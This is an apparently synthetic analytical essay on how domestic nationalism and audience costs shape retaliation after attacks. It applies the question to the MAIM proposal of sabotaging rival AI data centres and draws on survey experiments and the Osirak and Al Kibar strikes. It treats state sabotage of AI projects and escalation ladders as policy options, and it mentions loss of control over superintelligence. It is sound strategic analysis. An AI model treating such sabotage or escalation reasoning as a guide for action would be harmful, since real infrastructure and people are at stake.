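# Domestic Nationalism, Regime Legitimacy and the Decision to Retaliate After an Attack

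## Attack, retaliation and the audience at home

When one state attacks another, the attacked government must decide whether to respond with force, with something milder, or not at all. It has to consider what a response would achieve, what the attacker would do next, and how people at home would react. Once citizens learn of the attack, voters, party colleagues, generals and journalists may each judge the leader's response too weak or too dangerous. How far do these people determine what the government does?

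*Retaliation* is a harmful act against an attacker, done in response to the attack and meant to be seen as a response. For example, American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, days after a bomb killed American soldiers in a West Berlin discotheque, and President Reagan explained the connection on television the same evening. The *domestic audience* is the people at home whose support a leader needs, who may be the public, the ruling elite, or both. An American president has to consider voters and Congress, while a Chinese leader may have to consider the two dozen or so members of the Politburo more than public opinion.

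*Nationalism* is the feeling of belonging to a nation whose interests and honour deserve defending, so that an attack on the state feels like a personal insult. *Regime legitimacy* is the belief among citizens and elites that the rulers have a right to rule. It can rest on elections, prosperity or the defence of the nation's dignity. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, teaches that it ended a "century of humiliation" at foreign hands, and leaving a new humiliation unanswered would conflict with that account. The *rally effect* is a short-lived rise in support for a leader during a foreign crisis. George H. W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls reached 89% at the end of the Gulf War in 1991, but he lost the election the following year.

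### A plan that depends on the victim

Most past cases concern attacks on embassies, warships, aircraft and soldiers. AI has added a new kind of target: the laboratories that build the most advanced systems, and the data centres that house the computers used to train and run them. Data centres are large, fixed and costly, and they depend on local power, water and data lines that an enemy can also hit, as the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out. The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed that the danger is real.

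The best-known argument for attacking such places to hold back AI itself comes from Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In 2025 they described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner dominance. They argued that the great powers are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable.

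Their reasoning starts from superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. If only one state had such a system, it might develop new weapons so fast that its rivals could never catch up, and might even find a way around their nuclear arsenals. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure them, and if the makers lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including allies. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to wreck the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the plan, argues that they also have the means, because the data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government that expects sabotage should see less point in racing and more in negotiating.

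The escalation ladder begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. An attacker is supposed to climb it only if the rival carries on. The plan also includes advice to build data centres far from cities, so that an attacker could disable one without killing many people.

That advice has domestic political effects, whether or not its framers considered them. Fewer deaths mean fewer televised funerals and less demand for revenge. But distance from a data centre protects people only from the physical strike. The Modern War Institute notes that an attack on a data centre also harms every organisation that relies on it for storage, networking or AI. A strike in an empty desert could therefore still cut off customers a thousand miles away, who would want an explanation.

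Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Nuclear deterrence restrains a state because its victim would fire in return, whereas under MAIM a rival carries out sabotage as soon as it sees an imminent threat. The prospect of that sabotage can deter even where nobody could prove who was responsible. This fairly answers critics who objected that attackers might escape identification, but it leaves open how the victim will respond. Each step on the escalation ladder is meant to warn the victim's government that it has gone too far and give it a chance to stop. The government can take that chance only if it absorbs the attack or responds proportionately, rather than, for example, bombing the attacker's ports over a ruined training run.

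When Hendrycks and Khoja discuss domestic opinion, they mean opinion in the attacking state. They expect that once officials grasp the stakes, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens, because a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. To accept the same reasoning, the victim's citizens would have to agree that their own country's laboratory had been the aggressor. It is hard to imagine many of them agreeing in the week after a fire there.

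In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The last is that the deterred government responds to costs and benefits. MIRI warns that domestic political pressure, a leader's psychology or a sense of impending crisis could undermine this condition, and that the resulting decisions might look irrational or recklessly risk-seeking from outside. MIRI also objects that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, likely affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached. To deter a determined rival, the attacker would then have to threaten broader punishment. This would make the problem of domestic pressure worse, because the punishment would reach people who previously had no stake in the AI project and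 no opinion about it.

MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides continued more slowly, and the essay calls this dynamic stable. That is mildly encouraging, but the sabotage was covert and the sample small, so the games are weak evidence of how a government would respond to an attack its voters had seen. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect that the race for superintelligence could bring confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, with far less clarity about the rules. With little precedent for what counts as a proportionate reply, a leader will find it harder to persuade an angry public that a limited one is enough.

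### Strikes as a policy option

The idea has since moved closer to government. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here. It recommends that American policymakers use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they would intervene to keep China from building it. Stokes included military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to consider. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that he judged cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This is the same guess about the victim that underlies MAIM, applied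 to less severe attacks.

Within days, the Chinese news site Guancha reported the proposal under a headline that translates roughly as "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The story, 观察者网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), quoted an American arms analyst, William Hartung, on the danger of a hot war between two nuclear powers, and itself argued that technological competition is no reason to go to war. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government. One outlet's editorial line is poor evidence of what the Chinese public thinks. Still, before any attack had happened, the story presented data centres to its readers as civilian infrastructure and an American strike on one as aggression.

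### Delaney's three premises

The most explicit attempt to put a number on the victim's response comes from Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the United States as the country in the lead and China as the saboteur, while noting that similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed. He breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

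1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25% for the whole chain. The figures are one analyst's judgements and are mainly useful for showing where the argument is sensitive. The total depends heavily on the third estimate, which concerns what an American president would do after an attack. With the first two unchanged, lowering the third to 30% reduces the total to about 13%, and raising it to 90% increases the total to about 38%.

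Delaney's case for backing down rests largely on public opinion. He argues that dominance through superintelligence is not a priority for the American public, whereas avoiding nuclear war is, or would be if people had the possibility in mind, and that the government will still be accountable enough to prefer a settlement. China might make a settlement easier by limiting its own AI development in return. But Delaney acknowledges that giving way might look weak, which could let militarists and China hawks prevail. A president might avoid looking weak by presenting a slowdown as a response to America's own worries about safety. Delaney also acknowledges that the United States might continue AI development in hardened or scattered facilities, or might think China is bluffing.

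Delaney's argument for restraint relies on democratic accountability, but in a note he doubts that public opinion determines foreign policy very much, at least in the short term. If that doubt is justified, the public's fear of war does less to prevent war than his main argument suggests, and the views of a few advisers matter more. He also treats each country as a single actor making coherent decisions. This is a reasonable simplification for a first pass, but it leaves out the people who might stop a president from backing down.

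Delaney recognises that the premises also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. A public known to be vengeful may therefore help prevent an attack, but make war more likely if one comes anyway. For readers who would rather see the United States race ahead than submit to sabotage, Delaney suggests a credible commitment to severe retaliation. If the president made that commitment in public, breaking it would carry an *audience cost*, the support a leader loses at home by failing to act on a threat.

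### How pressure reaches a leader

"Domestic pressure" takes several forms, which may favor different responses to an attack. All of them depend on how likely the domestic audience is to learn of the attack and who carried it out.

The most obvious source of pressure to retaliate is the public. An attack can make people want to hit back, and a leader who visibly does nothing may lose their support even without having promised anything. But the public can also be afraid, and Delaney's argument depends on that fear. Rival politicians can gain by calling a leader weak, even if they don't want a war, and they wouldn't have to answer for its consequences.

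Hardliners are the officials, commanders, commentators and politicians who demand a harsher response than the leader has chosen. Officials and commanders are harder for the leader to ignore than critics in the press, because they brief the leader, draw up the options and command the forces that would carry them out.

The leader's own security in office underlies all of this. An elected president may lose the next election. In an autocracy, the danger comes from colleagues, and its size depends on how they share power. A leadership group that decides together can remove the person at the top, while a ruler who controls appointments and the security services has few people to fear. Having little to fear may make such a ruler calmer after an attack, or it may only leave him freer to follow his own temper.

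Finally, private citizens can hack a foreign country's computers out of nationalism without orders from their government, and that country may not believe they acted on their own. Retaliation can therefore begin even after a leader has chosen restraint.

### Two views of nationalism

Scholars and officials disagree about what causes these pressures, most sharply in the case of autocracies, where election results cannot settle the question.

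On one view, nationalism pushes leaders to retaliate. Years of schooling, films and anniversaries have taught people to expect their government to defend the nation's honour, and they hold it to that. If it fails, public anger at the foreign adversary can turn on the rulers, and rivals within the elite can exploit it. A leader may therefore retaliate even when he thinks it unwise, because restraint looks more dangerous to him personally than a foreign crisis.

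On the opposing view, leaders use nationalism as a tool. A government that controls the television news and the police decides how much people learn and which protests go ahead. It may let crowds gather to show a foreign government that public pressure rules out concessions, or to win support for something it already meant to do. The rally effect adds a temptation, since a foreign crisis can make an unpopular leader popular for a while. When the anger stops being useful, the government uses censors and police to suppress it.

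A crowd outside an embassy, with the police standing by, fits both accounts, since the government may be afraid to disperse it or may not want to. Timing is better evidence. If leaders are under real pressure, some of them should retaliate when they had wanted quiet, or suffer politically at home for holding back. If they are in control, public anger should rise and fall with official policy, and governments that want to back down should manage it without much trouble. One situation can also lead to the other, since a government that spends years encouraging national pride for its own purposes may later be unable to contain it.

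Under MAIM, a government that can reduce public anger can absorb the sabotage of a data centre, or respond symbolically, and then negotiate. If it cannot, an attacker who planned only limited escalation may have started one that neither government controls.

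## How public anger becomes a cost to a leader

Anger at a foreign attack constrains a government only if it harms the leader. Most research on how this happens starts with public threats, because a leader who makes one and then backs down gives people an obvious reason to complain.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treated a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that goes to whichever side holds out longer. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. The argument runs as follows:

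1. Two governments want the same thing, and neither knows how far the other would go to get it. Talk alone doesn't help, since a government with no intention of fighting would say the same things as one that means it.
2. The dispute is public. A leader who threatens force or moves troops does so in front of the people at home, and loses support if he then gives way. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more he loses.
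3. Escalation therefore carries information. A bluffing leader has good reason to get out early, so one who stays in is probably serious.
4. After enough escalation, backing down would cost a leader more than fighting. He has then locked himself in, even if he would have conceded quite happily in the first week.
5. If the rival sees this in time, the rival gives way. If both leaders lock themselves in before either finds out, they go to war.

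In Fearon's model, the military balance and the value of the stakes do not directly affect the outcome once a crisis has begun, because both governments knew about them beforehand. The outcome depends on which leader's domestic audience would punish a retreat more. Fearon expected this to favour democracies because their threats should be easier to believe.

Delaney's proposed commitment to severe retaliation relies on the same mechanism and could still hurt the president who made it if it failed to deter.

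### The cost of inaction

Suppose a foreign power wrecks a data centre, and the president had never said how he would respond to such an attack. He has no promise to break, so there is no audience cost. Voters may still be furious if he does nothing, and what he loses as a result is the *cost of inaction*.

Scholars sometimes use "audience cost" for both the cost of backing down from a threat and the cost of not responding to an attack. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, rightly object to this, because the two costs call for different behaviour. A leader can avoid audience costs by making only vague threats or none, but silence before an attack does not protect him from the cost of inaction. Snyder and Borghard cite the strategist Thomas Schelling on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling argued that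 someone who declines a public challenge to play has already played. A leader is in that position as soon as an attack on his country is reported. If he had also drawn a red line beforehand, he faces both costs.

### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the cost of inaction might change a leader's choice. The leader can do nothing, retaliate fully or stage a retaliation. Let *v* be the visibility of the attack, from 0 (nobody at home knows) to 1 (everybody knows what happened and who did it), and let *C* be the cost of inaction when *v* = 1. Full retaliation brings a strategic benefit *B* and an expected cost *K*, which includes the danger of escalation. Staged retaliation, a public counter-strike designed to satisfy people at home while doing limited damage, has a smaller benefit *b* and a smaller cost *k*, and removes a share *s* of the anger.

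The table uses *B* = 2, *K* = 5, *C* = 4, *b* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.75.

| Choice | Payoff to the leader | Almost secret (*v* = 0.1) | Fully public (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −*vC* | −0.4 | −4 |
| Full retaliation | *B* − *K* | −3 | −3 |
| Staged retaliation | *b* − *k* − (1 − *s*)*vC* | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Full retaliation is a bad choice on its merits because it loses 5 and gains 2. The leader does best by doing nothing when hardly anyone knows of the attack. If everyone knows, staging is the best option, and even full retaliation is better than doing nothing.

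With these numbers, staging a response is better than doing nothing once *v* passes about 0.17, so a fairly small leak is enough to make it the better choice. Full retaliation is better than doing nothing only when *v* is above 0.75. If the leader had publicly promised to respond, and the audience cost raised *C* from 4 to 6, the 0.75 threshold would fall to 0.5. If people are unconvinced by the staged response and it removes less than 37.5% of their anger, full retaliation becomes the best choice after a fully public attack.

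The model leaves out a lot. Some citizens will be more afraid of war than angry, which lowers *C*. The attacker may mistake a staged strike for a serious one, which raises *k*. A leader can also influence *v* and *C* by what he tells people. The experiments below mostly concern *C*.

### What an attack does to opinion

In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested whether an attack can make resistance more attractive, when it is supposed to discourage resistance by making it look more harmful. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea, and some also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane, killing the pilot.

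The shoot-down raised the share willing to use force to support the American claim from 40% to 64%. The share willing to run at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some further military deaths rose from 27% to 38%. These effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that American forces in the area were superior rather than inferior to China's.

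People may also infer something about China's intentions from a shoot-down, and they might reasonably favour force for that reason alone. To separate the effect of the harm from that of the information, the researchers wrote two further versions in which a Chinese jet flies dangerously close to an American one. In one it narrowly misses, and in the other it collides on the third pass and the American pilot dies. The Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both, so only luck determines the outcome. Support for force was still higher after the collision, at 58% against 46%. Tolerance for economic losses was also higher, though the effects on willingness to accept deaths and risk war were too small to distinguish from chance. A final group read about a pilot who died in a storm on a routine patrol, and this had no effect, so people became more willing to fight only when a foreign power had caused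 the death.

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang attribute this mainly to honour and reputation. After the shoot-down or the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but avoiding a deadly conflict still mattered most to them. This complicates Delaney's expectation that fear of war would push an American president towards a settlement, because support for force rose by 24 points even though respondents feared war.

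The experiment cannot show how people would react to an attack that wrecked machines but killed no one, because a pilot died in every version that provoked them. The researchers also measured support for force, not approval of a president who held back. They think it plausible that support for force would lower that approval, which is reasonable, but they did not test it.

People may also want to retaliate for economic harm. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which news of American trade barriers reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. The reaction was partly a wish to retaliate against the United States and partly a loss of enthusiasm for trade with any country.

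### Empty threats and tough talk in China

Fearon expected autocrats to have weaker domestic audiences. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, tested whether Chinese citizens mind broken threats at all. They surveyed 5,375 adults across three waves in 2014 and 2015. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than China's population as a whole.

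The first two waves, with 3,261 people, used a scenario that the political scientist Michael Tomz had used with Americans in 2007. One country invades its neighbour, and the respondents' own government either stays out or threatens to intervene and then backs down. How far it goes before backing down varies between versions. The table shows the rise in disapproval, in percentage points, compared with staying out.

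| How far the government went before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Display of force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Use of force, none of its soldiers killed | 6.8 | 23 |
| Use of force, some of its soldiers killed | 13 | 32 |

The American column fits Fearon's claim that the cost grows with escalation, but the Chinese column doesn't. Li and Chen suspect that Chinese respondents gave their government some credit for showing strength, which partly offset their annoyance at the retreat. The extra disapproval in China also came mostly from people who would otherwise have been neutral, while the government's supporters largely kept supporting it.

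In the third wave, 2,114 people answered questions about a United Nations peacekeeping mission, because an invasion in an unnamed region may mean little to Chinese readers. Breaking a promise to take part raised disapproval by 8.7 points on average, while keeping it caused no increase. Of those who gave a usable reason for disapproving, 62% mentioned China's international reputation or credibility.

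These are good estimates of audience costs, but none of the scenarios involves an attack on China. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) comes closer by asking about China's own territorial and maritime disputes. It reports two national experiments with Chinese internet users, run between October 2015 and March 2016. One used a hypothetical crisis and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster (vague threats not followed by action). Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, or when the researchers reminded people of China's past humiliation by foreign powers.

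Bluster is therefore an easy way to calm people down. In the model, it removes some of the anger and barely changes *k*, provided the leader never says exactly what he will do or when.

But a government that talks tough usually also describes what the foreigners did, and this seems to work against it. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act. Jessica Chen Weiss, who worked on both projects, described some of the evidence in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (2016). Disapproval of the Chinese government rose when the researchers reminded people that American B-52 bombers had crossed China's air defence zone in the East China Sea and that American reconnaissance flights had ignored Chinese warnings. Approval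 also dipped after each of two US Navy patrols through the South China Sea, on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, which took place while the survey was running.

The Navy, not the researchers, chose those dates, so other news could have contributed to the dips. Still, the dips are the closest this literature comes to measuring how much inaction after a real event hurts a leader, and they are the opposite of the rally effect. Official statements after an attack tend to combine bluster with a reminder of the injury. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and the answer probably depends on how long the government keeps the story in the news.

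The Chinese government could evidently tolerate the first of those dips. It responded mildly to the October U.S. patrol even though, as Andrew Chubb pointed out in *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?*, Chinese media had covered the patrol widely and foreign reporters had found plenty of nationalist outrage online.

### Making restraint acceptable

The reason a leader gives for backing down affects how much public approval he loses. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) describes a 2015 survey experiment in which Chinese respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan where their leader makes concessions. The experiment compared a plain concession with five other ways of backing down. Approval was higher than for the plain concession when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country,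 cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It was lower when he backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the threat of worse to come. If that threat is public, any slowdown by the victim looks like giving in to it, and Quek and Johnston's results suggest the public would find this the least forgivable reason for a concession. A private threat would let the victim's leader give another reason. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang suggest that this may be why governments often make coercive demands privately at first.

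American presidents have a similar way out. Snyder and Borghard describe an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could say that new information had made backing down the sensible choice. After an attack on a laboratory, intelligence showing that the laboratory's project had become dangerous might give a president that justification, if people believed it.

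Expectations of victory matter too. Davies, Edney and Wang (2022), in *Modelling Chinese Youth Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands*, surveyed Chinese students about sending the navy to islands that China and Japan both claim. Belief that China would win and dislike of the Japanese government both strongly predicted support. Nationalists were more supportive partly because they were more confident of winning. A government might therefore reduce their support by being frank about the odds, although these findings are correlations, and admitting military weakness is also politically damaging. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalysed survey and experimental data from China and the United States and found that people wanted less escalation after considering the dispute from the other side's point of view, which seems hard for a public to do in the days after an attack.

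A leader will also care about what he gets in return for losing public support. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates a model of repeated disputes in which a country will accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. If an attacker might repeat its sabotage whenever the victim restarts its computers, the victim can't expect that kind of peace from absorbing the damage. It would be more willing to absorb the damage as part of a settlement.

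### The case against audience costs

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs have much effect in real crises. They searched for cases since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an autocracy. The best evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed using force but still punished its leader for threatening it and then backing down. They found no clear case of this.

Leaders rarely commit themselves plainly. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which let them say later that the condition for acting had not been met or that a boycott had fulfilled the threat.

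People also care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier speech. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum of the crises Snyder and Borghard studied, yet the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it. Where the public does seem to punish a retreat, it often wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1898 the British were already furious at French encroachment on the Nile when Lord Salisbury's government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters, so the anger explains the commitment rather than resulting from it.

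Foreign governments may also fail to notice the pressure that public anger puts on a leader. Snyder and Borghard point to psychological research showing that people see an opponent as more united than it is and attribute its behaviour to character rather than pressure. China's state-led nationalism is particularly hard to read. According to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, outsiders could interpret a wave of outrage as a credible signal, a bluff, a distraction from problems at home or a symptom of factional struggle.

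The statistical evidence that democracies make more credible threats also has problems. In a 2012 article, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reviewed the best-known studies and found that most cases in the studies' datasets contained no relevant threat. When they counted only explicit coercive threats, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

Defenders of the theory reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the punishment is real but rarely visible. This argument is logically sound, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that the consequences can then be observed.

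Public disapproval of broken threats is well established in experiments. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found that the results generalised well. This suggests that people in very different democracies share the reaction. In a real crisis, however, other news competes for the public's attention, and the leader argues that no threat was broken.

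None of this is much evidence against the view that inaction can hurt a leader politically. Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. But this public concern does not force a leader to retaliate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft and killed its pilot. Kennedy's commanders pressed him to strike back. He refused, offered Khrushchev a deal, and ended the crisis without retaliating.

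### From disapproval to danger

Even if respondents answer honestly, a 12-point rise in disapproval is weak evidence about a ruler's chances of staying in power. In a democracy, the next election may be years away and may be decided by the price of food. For autocracies, Li and Chen take three conditions from the political scientist Jessica Weeks: the domestic audience must have some way to punish the leader, it must dislike his backing down, and foreigners must be able to observe all this. Most of the experiments test only whether the audience dislikes his backing down.

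Li and Chen asked some of their disapproving respondents what they would do. About 52% said they would forward critical posts online, 23% would write their own, and 24% would do nothing. Li and Chen argue that this should worry Beijing, because online complaints can grow into street protests.

Three quarters of Li and Chen's respondents said they would post or forward something, but that is easy to say in a survey. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) measured something closer to action, which was whether people in China were willing to send the government critical feedback on a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos reduced opposing feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42%, and critical videos raised it by 6.6 points, or 58%. Those figures imply that only about 11% of the comparison group were willing to send any. Anger at a foreigner after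 an attack may feel safer to express than opposition to a domestic law, but 11% is still far below three quarters.

The people best placed to punish a Chinese leader for backing down may be less inclined to do so than other citizens. In Li and Chen's data, backing down raised disapproval by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party and by 6.3 points among members. But senior officials may differ from ordinary members and have their own reasons to object. Davies and colleagues note that people inside the system could use nationalist feeling against one another, or to win a bigger military budget. A leader with a strong rival might then have to worry about even a small change in public opinion.

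## Secret attacks and acknowledged attacks

A leader faces no public pressure to retaliate until people at home learn of an attack. The attacker may announce it as a boast or a warning, or the victim may do so to win sympathy abroad. If both keep quiet, a reporter, a disgruntled official, a third government or, increasingly, a private citizen can still reveal it. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, points to commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat, the research group that apparently unmasked the Russian agents who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. British officials reportedly learned of some of Bellingcat's findings only shortly before the public did.

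Some attacks stay secret from everyone but the two governments. Others become *open secrets*, which means the press has reported them and most people who follow the news know who was responsible, but the attacker won't admit it. In an acknowledged attack, the attacker openly claims responsibility. Secrecy keeps visibility low in the model of the leader's choice, and even a denial that few people believe may make inaction less damaging for the leader.

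### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American pilots almost every day. According to Winter-Levy, US intelligence agencies concluded in 1951 and 1952 that a "de facto air war" was under way, with as many as 30,000 Russians involved and more than 150 aircraft flying daily combat missions. The American government could have embarrassed Moscow by publishing this, but it kept the secret for decades.

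The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both governments kept silent because they wanted to keep the war limited and publicity would have made this harder. If Americans had learned that Russians were shooting down their airmen, many would have demanded attacks on Soviet bases, and President Truman would have had to choose between a wider war and looking weak.

Secrecy also allowed the two governments to read each other's intentions. Soviet leaders cared enough about North Korea to fight for it, but hiding their pilots suggested that they didn't want an open war with the United States. When American officials detected the pilots and said nothing, Soviet leaders could infer that Washington wanted to limit the war too. Carson calls this collusion, though the governments don't have to agree to it or even discuss it. He thinks governments learned its value from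 the First World War, when hawks at home helped turn a regional conflict into a general one.

In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), the reviewer John Schuessler noted that Carson's theory correctly accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. But Schuessler suspected that great powers fight secretly only where they can accept losing, and he doubted that they would fight secretly over Taiwan. The same doubt applies to MAIM, because its supporters assume that neither side can accept losing the race for superintelligence.

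Carson limits the theory to long covert campaigns in wars that could spread. He said in an interview (E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, 2019) that secrecy around isolated raids often has other causes. A single strike on a reactor or a data centre therefore falls outside his evidence, although his reasoning about hawks at home could still apply.

### Osirak and Al Kibar

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel announced the raid the next day. Its statement, sent to the United Nations in the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), accused Saddam Hussein of preparing to make atomic bombs for use against Israeli cities. It also warned that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people.

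Israel had meant to say less about the attack. The US State Department's situation report from that morning, *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981), records Israel's deputy defence minister saying that his government would wait until someone asked about the attack and then play it down. Prime Minister Menachem Begin would issue a statement only if Iraq made an announcement. The Iraqi media had not mentioned the raid, and although people in Baghdad knew that Israeli aircraft had come, the rumours did not yet include damage to the reactor. Both governments had kept quiet for most of a day when Amman Radio, in Jordan, broadcast a sketchy report of a joint Israeli-Iranian operation. Israel gave its own version only after that broadcast, according to Time's *Attack*.

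The election at the end of the month may have given Begin another reason not to mind the publicity. Time noted a "persistent odor of electioneering" around some of his other actions. The publicity caused offence abroad, and one speaker in the UN Security Council debate condemned Israel for "reveling publicly" in the attack.

Iraq confirmed the raid and complained to the Security Council, which condemned Israel unanimously. Saddam called on other countries to help the Arabs obtain atomic bombs, but he did not order a military response. Iraq did not attack Israel until the Gulf War of 1991, which had other causes. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (The Independent, 2021) describes American documents suggesting that the strike may have encouraged him to step up his pursuit of nuclear weapons, which may have been a slower form of retaliation.

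In 2007 Israel planned its attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor to avoid publicity. Its intelligence service had found photographs of the reactor, Al Kibar, which Syria was secretly building in the desert with North Korean help. Makovsky (2012) interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike*. Psychologists who had profiled President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate if Israel did not claim the strike, which officials called leaving him a "zone of denial". Israel therefore chose a small raid over a large one. Shortly after midnight on 6 September, Israeli aircraft dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the reactor, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

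Israel said nothing, but Syria's state news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions in deserted areas and done no damage. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the United Nations continued to insist that Israel had bombed nothing.

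Israeli officials worked to protect these denials. They asked the leaders of Egypt and Jordan not to comment, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice persuaded the administration to stay silent. In his memoir, quoted in PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, Bush later wrote that Olmert had wanted to avoid anything that might "force Assad to retaliate".

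Assad never retaliated for Israel's strike on his reactor. By February 2008 his government was holding indirect peace talks with Israel. American officials briefed Congress on the reactor that April, and Israel formally admitted the strike in March 2018. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence* reported that Syria stayed silent even after that admission.

### How much the silence explains

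Iraq did not retaliate in 1981 after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor and announced the raid, so Israel's silence may not be what kept the peace in 2007. Saddam had good reasons for restraint, since he was nine months into a war with Iran, whose aircraft had already damaged the reactor, and Iraq has no border with Israel.

Assad's forces were also much weaker than Israel's, and he had kept them out of Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. When Israel bombed a camp near Damascus in October 2003 and publicly acknowledged it, Assad complained to the Security Council but did not retaliate. His restraint then is probably the best evidence that he might have held back in 2007 even if Israel had acknowledged that year's strike.

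Still, a reactor mattered far more to him than a camp, and people at the time expected a response. Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018) reports that the Israeli military was preparing for Syrian missile strikes on large cities. Soon after the strike, an analyst wrote in Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6* that some kind of retaliation was "all but certain". These fears may also explain why Israel handled the two raids differently. Attackers have the most reason to stay silent when they most fear retaliation, so a simple comparison of secret and acknowledged attacks will tend to understate how well secrecy prevents it.

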